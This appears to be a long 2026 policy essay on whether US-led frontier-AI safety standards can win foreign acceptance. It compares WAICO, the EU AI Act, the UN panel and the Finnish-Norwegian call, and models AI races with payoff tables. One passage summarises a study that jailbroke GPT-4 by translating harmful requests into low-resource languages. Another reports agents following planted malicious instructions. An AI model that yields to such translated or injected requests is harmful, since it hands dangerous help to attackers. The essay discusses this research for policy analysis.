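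Anu Bradford extended the argument to the European Union in "The Brussels Effect" (2012). A company that must meet European rules may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere than to run two versions of its business. In 2018, for example, Microsoft gave customers worldwide the main rights in the EU's data-protection law. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. The de jure effect follows when foreign governments write similar rules into law, often because companies that already comply want their domestic rivals to do the same.

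She gives five conditions. The market must be large, its regulators must be capable, and its rules must be strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. And it must be impractical or too expensive for a company to sell one product in the strict market and another elsewhere.

American AI meets some of these conditions. The American market is large, and few ambitious developers would willingly give it up. Training a frontier model is expensive, so developers will usually sell the same model, with the same trained safety behaviour, in every country. The June restriction showed how hard it can be to separate customers by country. It covered only foreign persons, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by withdrawing the models from everyone.

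Developers can vary other features of AI models by country without training a new model. They can apply different filters, keep different logs or admit different customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to partners that the government had approved. A standard on who may use a model, or on how its use is monitored, can therefore be limited to one country, unlike a standard on the model's trained behaviour.

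The American rules are also weak. Bradford argues that strict rules spread because a company that meets them usually satisfies looser ones too. A voluntary American guideline with no penalty doesn't require foreign developers to do anything. Meanwhile, American companies have signed the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, so the EU may be influencing American companies on general-purpose AI.

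The direction of trade is another difference. California and the EU set conditions for firms that wanted to sell to their residents, while the White House is counting on rules and habits spreading abroad with American products. That works only while foreigners keep buying those products, and they have alternatives. Rasser notes that American AI already costs more than less advanced but capable Chinese models, and that each unpredictable interruption pushes developers, companies and governments towards a rival's technology. Open-weight models make the US approach weaker still, because someone abroad can download one and run it without any continuing relationship with the developer.

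Rasser replies that a credible review would help American models sell. He compares it with FedRAMP, the US programme that gives cloud services a security authorisation federal agencies can reuse, and expects foreign buyers to value an AI certificate in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, since the agencies that reuse a FedRAMP authorisation all belong to one government. Still, a hospital in Warsaw that can't test a model may well pay more for one that a competent public body has examined. It would have less reason to pay for a developer's voluntary promise. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution similarly thought that governments should accept industry's offer to help the G7 set AI standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. On this reasoning, American standards are most likely to spread abroad through the market if Washington first makes them binding at home.

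## The case that other countries will not accept them

On 21 September 2026, the day OpenAI asked the United States to lead the writing of global standards, 22 political leaders recruited by the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for a different arrangement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before release, which OpenAI had ruled out for its global standards. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution for AI, an idea close to the "global governance" that the Trump administration rejects. The signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, five of the ten countries whose AI institutes OpenAI hoped to build on.

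Governments like these may well use American tests, but sceptics doubt that they will accept American leadership. The sceptics raise five main objections, some much stronger than others.

### The stated aim of dominance

CAISI has orders to ensure US dominance of international standards and to oppose foreign regulation of American technology. Foreign officials who know this have to ask whether each clause in an American draft makes models safer or merely suits American companies.

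Chinese officials already make this argument. Xi Jinping opened China's main AI conference in July with a warning against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* calls a clear rebuke of American policy. At the UN Security Council in September, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, said that opposition to global rules served some major powers' wish to keep their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Trump had told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead.

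A defender of US leadership would reply that a good test of hacking ability is good no matter who wrote it. This is true of any document that outsiders can check in full. If engineers in Seoul run a published test and get the same scores as engineers in Maryland, the commerce secretary's motives hardly matter.

Motives matter more where a standard leaves room for discretion, as the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models does. Other countries cannot work out that threshold from a published rule, so they have to rely on the NSA director's good faith, and a declared aim of dominance bears on whether they can trust it. The objection is therefore mainly about procedure, and it weakens as American methods become more open.

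### Thresholds without a vote

The NSA's threshold affects people outside the United States, because American officials can help choose who gets a covered model first. Suppose they choose American banks, which use the model to find flaws in their software. A bank in Nairobi with the same software has to wait for the model, while attackers can already learn of the flaws from the patches. Kenya has no vote on the threshold or the choice of partners, and the forum Nguyen proposes for allies would not give it one.

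One reply is that states are free to refuse a standard, so adopting one is consent. Another is that giving every state a vote would slow the work without improving it, since most governments have nobody who can judge a test of a frontier model.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that serves them badly can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). The defender in effect offers foreign governments exit instead of voice, which is fair only while exit is easy. But if American standards spread through exports, as the White House expects, a country that refuses them will lose access to products its hospitals and banks depend on, and its consent will mean little. The two parts of the American case therefore conflict, because the market power that spreads a standard also makes countries less free to refuse it.

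The point about speed and expertise is stronger. It supports leaving the design of tests to the few governments that can do it, but not letting them decide how much danger everyone else must live with, because that decision takes no special knowledge of machine learning. The objection about participation is therefore serious for thresholds but mild for measurements.

### The focus on AGI

American officials talk about superintelligence, and CAISSI tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but many governments rank other matters higher. China appealed to these governments when it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July. WAICO's priorities are building skills and access in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with those who need it, and supporting the UN, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global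 AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. At a WAICO meeting in Beijing, Iranian officials asked for affordable and non-discriminatory access to models and computing power, according to *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* in the Tehran Times.

A UN vote in November gives a rough measure of how widely governments share this concern. In the General Assembly's Second Committee, Russia proposed a resolution that called for wider access to AI for developing countries and warned against a few companies and states monopolising it. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. The vote was not on American standards, and the 99 states that withheld support may have disliked the sponsors, who included Belarus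 and North Korea, more than the content. CNews reports that Western resistance centred on the exchange of technology.

The practical objection is more persuasive than the diplomatic one. A Kenyan health ministry choosing a model for its clinics needs to know whether the model gives correct medicine doses in Swahili, and who is liable if it doesn't. A test for AGI would not measure the model's accuracy on doses or settle who is liable. Researchers also dispute the definition of AGI, so any duty that began when a model reached it would depend on who had the power to declare that it had.

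A defender can answer that the gravest dangers would hit poor countries hardest, because a pathogen spreads fastest where there are few doctors and a hospital without security staff is an easy target. Every standard needs a scope, and the UN can work on access while the United States works on toxins. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa seem to agree at least in part, because both signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, which is about frontier models. But the call also asks governments not to widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI. The American counterpart is an export programme that sells access.

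Security and language concerns overlap more than either side suggests. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79 per cent of the requests when an attacker could try several such languages, though it refused almost all of them in English. The model is long out of date, so the figure is little evidence about current models. Still, an English-only safety test can miss a way round the safeguards that a Zulu speaker would find quickly.

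The objection is weak against any single test but much stronger against the claim that a set of such tests amounts to a global framework for AI.

### Tests aimed at adversaries

CAISSI is under orders to search for backdoors and foreign influence only in adversaries' models. On 30 September 2025, its predecessor published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center gave these models and several American ones the same security tests. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task, a finding any buyer could use. But the center also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading, and it reported no equivalent count for US government narratives.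 Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

The choice of tests can thus be partisan even when every score is accurate. The center's defenders reply that somebody has to examine Chinese models, and that a finding doesn't become false because a rival made it. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a laboratory in São Paulo can download a model and repeat the security tests. This makes the center's most partisan-looking work the easiest to check. Few outsiders can repeat its pre-release tests of closed American models, which depend on the developers' cooperation.

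The center could answer most of this objection without waiting for Congress. It could test every important model for backdoors, including American ones, publish the scores regardless of which country's models did badly, and have an institute in a third country repeat some of the work. It would then sometimes have to publish poor results for American products, which is hard to reconcile with its orders to promote them.

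### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

If American officials relied on the classified benchmark that Trump ordered in June to tell Brazil that a model is too dangerous to deploy, Brazil's regulator could not tell whether the model is dangerous, the test is poor, or someone in Washington wants Brazil to buy a different model.

A defender can reply that allied intelligence services routinely share classified evidence, so the British and Australian governments could probably see much of what the Americans see. Officials can also keep the hacking tasks secret while publishing which skills they test, how they score them, how often human experts succeed, and how often repeated runs give different results. That would satisfy many technical critics, but Brazil and Kenya would still have to take the results on trust.

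The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles a comparable problem. Its inspectors see confidential details of nuclear plants and must protect them, but they answer to an international organisation with member states on its board. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a similar body for AI within the UN. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, he would leave its form open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of its link to the UN. The comparison suggests that governments can accept secret evidence if they trust whoever holds it. They have less reason to trust an intelligence service of the country that sells the leading products.

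### Whether good results can make up for lack of participation

A defender of US-led standards might concede much of this but argue that results matter more than who sets the standards. Airline passengers don't ask which countries wrote the airworthiness rules. If American tests reliably caught dangerous models, a government that rejected the tests because it had no vote on them would be putting its own citizens at risk for a principle.

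This argument has some historical support. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from about a dozen rich countries, agreed how much capital international banks should hold. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rules, though most had taken no part in writing them. But the 2008 financial crisis exposed weaknesses in the rules, and in 2009 the committee admitted Brazil, China, India and others. Good results had been enough to win acceptance before the crisis, but afterward the committee also had to let more countries take part.

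Results can only persuade people who are able to see them, and here frontier AI is a hard case. A faulty airworthiness rule shows up in crash statistics. A test for help with biological weapons is meant to prevent an event that may never happen anyway. Suppose CAISSI had cleared 40 models and none had gone on to cause serious harm. If each clearance carried the same independent probability p of such a failure, a clean record would have probability

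(1 − p)⁴⁰

which is still 5 per cent when p is about 0.07. So a perfect record over 40 models would not rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that one clearance in 14 leads to disaster. Nobody would fly on those terms. Evidence that a test works has to come mostly from its design, which brings the question back to procedure: outsiders must be able to examine the design before they can credit the results.

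People must also agree on what counts as a good result. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a global institution must bring benefits that states could not get without it. Because people disagree about what justice requires of such institutions, they argue that it must also give outsiders reliable information and the means to contest its aims. An American test might fully protect American networks but do nothing about fraud conducted in Hausa, and people with different goals could disagree about whether it had succeeded.

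Good results can probably make up for a lack of participation in designing a measurement, if others can reproduce the measurement. They are a poor substitute for participation when officials choose which dangers to measure or how much danger to tolerate, because the people left out might have chosen differently. This is a narrower defence of US leadership than the White House's, but it would cover much of what OpenAI proposed.

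### The alternatives on offer

Governments that share these objections can support other initiatives, but none yet offers a working substitute for American testing. The creators of these initiatives also have their own interests.

| Initiative | Who decides | Power over a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call (September 2026) | Leaders who choose to sign | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | The General Assembly, which appoints the panel | None |
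| WAICO (July 2026) | A council of its member states | None so far |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (2024 and 2025) | EU institutions | Fines for breaching the Act |

The signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call want an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They come from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Several news reports said 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which is not a country. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, and that the call is not binding and sets no thresholds.

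Some of the absences may reflect rivalry over who leads. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister would rather develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. It also suggests that other governments may want to launch their own text. Støre hopes that the G7 and G20 will take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN.

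The call does better than the American approach on participation, since leaders from five continents signed and others still can, but it has no procedures or results to judge. The signatories also have little to lose from mandatory testing, because few of their countries host a leading developer and the cost would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 without a vote. The panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. They are to summarise the evidence each year without recommending policy, and their remit excludes military AI. The dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss that evidence, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

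When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. No other initiative has wider participation. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The objection is hard to explain as a wish to avoid burdens, because the panel can't impose any. But CAISI has a large advantage in results, because the panel's members have no right to enter a laboratory or test an unreleased model. They can tell a government what researchers have published about a danger, but little about the model a company will release next month.

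In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November. Pakistan's foreign minister has spoken of about 50, according to SANA's *باكستان تنضم إلى منظمة عالمية في الذكاء الاصطناعي تقودها الصين*, but China's count is safer because it comes from the host.

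Countries that signed the agreement had not necessarily ratified it. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature was the first to ratify, on 6 November. Russia's government accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Pakistan's foreign minister expected the council to hold its first meeting in mid-December.

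China's offer to developing countries is more specific than the American one, though modest. Xi promised them 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. That is fewer than eight a year for each of some 130 developing countries, if the places are divided evenly. China also offers cheap open-weight models, which Beijing can't switch off once they have been downloaded. That may matter more than the training to a government worried about being cut off.

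WAICO meets some of the same criteria better than others. Its rules let any state join and give members seats on the council that takes decisions. But China proposed the organisation, hosts it, holds the treaty and supplies most of the technology, and no G7 or EU country had joined at the launch. A small member that needs Chinese models and training will find it awkward to vote against China, much as an American ally would find it awkward to vote against the United States. WAICO has not yet published a test or a standard, so there is almost nothing to assess on procedure and results. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or the de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards.

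People in member countries share the doubt. *China's AI wave*, a column in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, recalls American talk of "dominance" through exports of the American stack, then warns that Beijing wants developing countries to depend on Chinese infrastructure and will promote state-centred AI. It urges Pakistan to settle its own priorities before "the Chinese AI wave" sweeps it away. The objection to standards written for another country's advantage therefore applies to China as well as the United States.

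Membership in WAICO is also weak evidence of loyalty to China. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa joined but also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. Five members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN signed at WAICO's founding, and Brunei and Vietnam followed, while Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste stayed out. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes this early split to differing needs and partnerships rather than a clear division into camps. Most of these governments seem to want as many suppliers and forums as they can get. They could use an American test as one option among several without accepting that the United States should lead.

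The EU's AI Act and its code of practice are the most developed rival to an American standard. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" if they sell in the EU. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics, civil-society groups and others took part. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign. From August 2026 the Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

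The European code is close in content to what the Americans want. It requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capability; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. CAISSI's mandate includes most of the first two. The code also has the kind of incident reporting scheme that OpenAI asked for in September 2026. A signatory must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. A government that prefers the European code is therefore probably more concerned with who set the rules and whether anyone can enforce them than with which risks they cover.

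The code was drafted more openly than a classified benchmark, because the experts published successive drafts and took comments. But it is open to the same complaint about participation as the American thresholds, since a Brazilian company could comment but Brazil had no vote. European governments can partly answer that complaint by pointing to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which countries outside Europe can join. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists Canada, Israel and Japan among the signatories and records the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. However, the convention sets out general duties for states and contains no tests for frontier models.

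The EU's weak point is showing results. Developers do much of the risk assessment themselves and send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office, while the public may see a summary at most. Foreign regulators therefore have to trust the EU for part of the evidence, as they would have to trust the US. The AI Office has also had little time to show that it can find dangers that developers miss.

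The EU also has interests at stake, though they are less obvious than those of the United States or China. Bradford's Brussels effect is a form of power, and European officials know it. Stricter rules can help European suppliers who sell trustworthiness because they cannot match American models on capability. Europe also has few leading developers, of which Mistral in France is the best known, so mostly American companies pay for compliance and risk fines when the EU makes a frontier standard enforceable.

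## The argument that rules binding only US developers help their rivals

Many Americans fear that binding domestic rules like Europe's would fall mainly on American companies. They argue that if Congress binds American developers and nobody binds Chinese ones, the United States may become a little safer and then lose the technology to a government it trusts less. President Trump is the most prominent advocate of this competitive-disadvantage argument. In September 2026 he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Leavy (2026), a commentary that took his side, is titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

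The argument has four premises, and it needs all of them:

- Binding standards slow developers down or raise their costs.
- Foreign rivals do not carry the same burden.
- The American lead is small enough for the difference to matter.
- Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the standard prevents.

### What each premise requires

Most binding standards take some engineers' time away from training models, since someone has to prepare evidence for auditors. But a rule that slows American developers can still help protect their lead. In September the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, KPBS reports. If the agencies are right, requiring American companies to guard their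 models against copying and theft might preserve more of their lead than they would lose by complying.

Chinese developers face regulation too, so the argument depends on whether rivals face an equivalent of the particular rule under discussion. Since August 2023, China has had binding rules on generative AI services offered to its public, including limits on content and, for many services, a security assessment. An American company would probably be wrong to complain that it faces stricter rules on chatbot content than its Chinese competitors do, but it would have a better case if it complained about a limit on automated AI research.

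Whether the lead is small enough depends on the kind of delay. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic. A 30-day review before every release costs about one month of that lead, once, provided that researchers can start on the next model while the review is under way. A speed limit that makes American progress 20 per cent slower costs two months of lead in the first ten months and the whole lead in 40. Rivals who learn by copying may slow down too, because they have less to copy. The lead that remains is

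lead left = L − D + S

where L is the lead before the rule, D is the delay at home, and S is the delay that the slower American frontier causes the rival. People who use the argument usually discuss D and leave out S.

They also seldom specify what the lead consists of. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country could have the best model for hard mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. He argues that a higher benchmark score matters strategically only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan seems to have noticed the same gap when he said that the United States needed a "metric for winning", as quoted in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

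The premise about harm is a comparison. Let q be the amount by which a rule raises the probability of losing the lead, and C the cost of losing it. Let r be the amount by which the rule lowers the probability of some harm, and H the size of that harm. The argument against the rule then requires

q × C > r × H

American officials mostly emphasize how much harm would follow if China got ahead on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). But even enormous harm would not settle whether a rule is worth adopting, because a light rule may hardly change the chance that China gets ahead.

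Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run risks that American companies are working to prevent, and thinks China could dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong. Bauschard, who accepts that the United States can't simply stop, argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese state. If loss of control is the main danger, H and C are hard to separate, since a runaway American system would also harm Americans. A large American lead also has risks, and Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI and its own chance to act was disappearing.

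### Three meanings of "US-only"

People call a rule "US-only" when it binds only developers based in the United States, when the United States enforces it only in its own market, or when only Americans wrote it. The argument's first two premises depend on which meaning is used. The other two concern the size and value of the lead, which are the same under all three meanings.

| Meaning of "US-only" | Do US developers carry a burden? | Do foreign rivals escape it? |
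|---|---|---|
| Binds only US-based developers | Yes, wherever they sell | Yes, even when they sell to Americans |
| Enforced only in the US market | Yes, on what they sell at home | Only outside that market |
| Written by the US alone | Only if a law binds them | Only if no law binds them too |

The argument is strongest against a rule that binds only US-based developers. A Chinese company could then sell an untested model to a hospital in Ohio while its American competitor waited for an audit. Congress could remove that particular unfairness by applying the rule to anyone who sells models in the US, as the EU's AI Act does in Europe.

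A market rule removes much of the commercial complaint but leaves a good deal of the military one. The Chinese company has to pass the same test as American developers or give up its American customers. If the rule concerns training, however, the company keeps its advantage in China and perhaps in Brazil, because American developers can't easily vary training by country. The rule also has little effect on a laboratory that uses its best model only for its own research or for its country's army, which are the uses that most worry people who fear a Chinese military lead.

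If "US-led" means only that Americans wrote the rules, the argument doesn't apply directly. If China adopted and enforced an American-written test, Chinese developers would bear the burden regardless of who wrote it. The objection about participation remains, and it could matter indirectly, because a government shut out of the drafting is less likely to bind its own companies. The Toda Peace Institute therefore wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting testing standards. It also wants the power to certify the most dangerous systems to belong to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond one coalition.

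### The same premises, two conclusions

Even if all four premises are true, they count only against binding rules that are one-sided. A government that accepts the premises can give up on binding rules or try to bind its rivals as well.

The Trump administration has chosen not to bind its developers. Trump opposed calls to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Bessent was milder in May, when American and Chinese delegations were discussing guardrails in Beijing. He said "What we don't want to do is stifle innovation" and called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also believed that China wanted to talk because the United States was ahead. On this view, the United States should negotiate from strength, and a rule that shrank its lead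 would weaken its negotiating position. The view is coherent, but it leaves open how large a lead would be enough to start bargaining over binding rules.

Many people who build AI models accept the premises of this argument and want international coordination. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

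The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies feel this pressure. It is weaker evidence that they want binding rules, because it does not mention any. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they also disagree with one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would rather the laboratories voluntarily design the mechanisms before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response.

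Amodei, who also signed, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies.
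2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The competitive-disadvantage argument limits how far Amodei's plan can go. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, and he would lengthen that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He thinks what the two sides could agree on depends on how much either would gain by cheating. According to Kumari, he thinks they might ban certain dangerous uses, test models for acute risks, create a global standards body or perhaps limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A general limit on AI progress would be much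 harder to agree on, because the incentive to break it could be enormous. He wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that breaking it would not bring an existential military advantage.

The Chinese government objected to the combination of cooperation and restriction. KPBS quotes a foreign ministry spokesman warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and reports that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Asking a rival to accept shared limits while working to hold it back is awkward but not hopeless, since the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years when the two countries negotiated limits on nuclear weapons.

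Two leading American developers take the danger of a Chinese lead seriously, yet both think that at least some binding American rules can come before an agreement with China. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, had already written in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), "National legislation is also critical for a US-led international framework". He wanted the most capable developers to meet requirements on audits, incident reporting, security and whistleblower protection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would add embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

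### A two-state example

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, and the same reasoning applies to states. Suppose the United States and a rival each choose strict or lax rules, and neither can see the other's choice in time to respond. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are symmetrical.

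| Choices | Starting case | After 4 becomes 2 | After 0 also becomes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state strict, rival lax | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| This state lax, rival strict | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both lax | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the starting case, each state does better with lax rules whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a strict rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a lax one. Both states therefore choose lax rules and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were strict. This case assumes that getting ahead through carelessness is worth more than shared safety, and that being the only careful state is the worst outcome. If these assumptions hold, a promise to be strict isn't enough, because each state would break it if it could. An agreement therefore needs inspections and penalties that change the payoffs.

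Suppose instead that being lax against a strict rival yields 2 rather than 4. This assumes that winning through carelessness is worth less, perhaps because the winner would have a powerful system that it could not control. Strictness is now the best reply to a strict rival, since it yields 3, but laxity is still better against a lax rival, by 1 to 0. It is therefore stable for both states to be strict or for both to be lax, and which outcome they reach depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will be strict with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from strictness and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from laxity. Strictness is better when p is above one half. Verification helps even without penalties, because it raises p.

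If the payoff to a strict state with a lax rival also rises, from 0 to 2, strictness is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 3 instead of 2 against a strict rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a lax one. This change assumes that a strict state loses little when its rival is lax, which could be true if the rules cost little to follow, if the strict state had a long lead, or if buyers paid more for a tested model. In that case, the United States should bind its developers without waiting for other countries.

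If the 0 rises to 2 but the 4 stays the same, each country does best by doing the opposite of its rival, regulating strictly if the rival is lax and laxly if the rival is strict. An American who was certain that China would never regulate its developers would then have a reason to regulate American ones, which is the reverse of the usual conclusion.

Governments can also create incentives to accept strict rules. Lehane quotes a proposal by Sam Altman for a US-led forum that makes AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This incentive would work best on countries that need American models, and much less well on China, which has its own.

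The example leaves out a great deal, including competition between companies inside each state. The same pressure affects individuals. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote that slacking off would not save his job from AI, because other companies would develop their models anyway. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes his conclusion: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

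### What a lead does in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the lead in a race between several teams to build a transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

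A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one. Here e stands for "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Its expected payoff from overtaking is therefore just under s − Δ, while staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e. The most safety that the leader can afford without tempting the follower is therefore

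s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same advantage allows a safety level of 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, but the formula supports Amodei's claim that the size of the lead limits how far the leader can slow down. It also suggests a drawback of describing AI as a contest that a country must win whatever the consequences, because people who believe this have higher enmity and can be less cautious with the same lead.

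In the formula, a developer's safety level depends on its lead over its nearest rival, which for an American laboratory is probably another American laboratory. Suppose the leading company is 0.05 ahead of its closest American competitor and 0.2 ahead of the best Chinese one, with enmity of 1 throughout. Without rules, its safety level can be no higher than 0.05, or the American competitor would overtake it. A law requiring a safety level of 0.2 from every American developer would let them use the lead over China for safety rather than for competing with one another, and China still could not overtake them. So a rule that binds only Americans can make sense even in a race, as long as it requires no more safety than the lead over foreign rivals allows.

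A stricter law would make the Chinese developer the winner. If the law required a precaution level of 0.9, the Chinese developer could overtake by choosing slightly less than 0.7, and in the model it would have no reason to go lower. At an enmity of 1, the United States counts losing the race as a disaster, but the probability of an actual disaster would fall from 80 to about 30 per cent. A government such as Kenya's would prefer the stricter law if it feared an accident and didn't mind who won. The competitive-disadvantage argument is therefore much more persuasive to Americans than to the other countries whose acceptance the United States wants.

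That result is less certain than the model makes it look. The model assumes that the follower knows how to make its AI safe and takes as much care as the race allows, whereas Amodei expects Chinese projects to be less careful than that. It also assumes that the race has a single finish and that the loser cannot cause harm. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, as can better information about who is ahead. If a government published an official "metric for winning", a team slightly behind could use it to see how many precautions it needed to drop.

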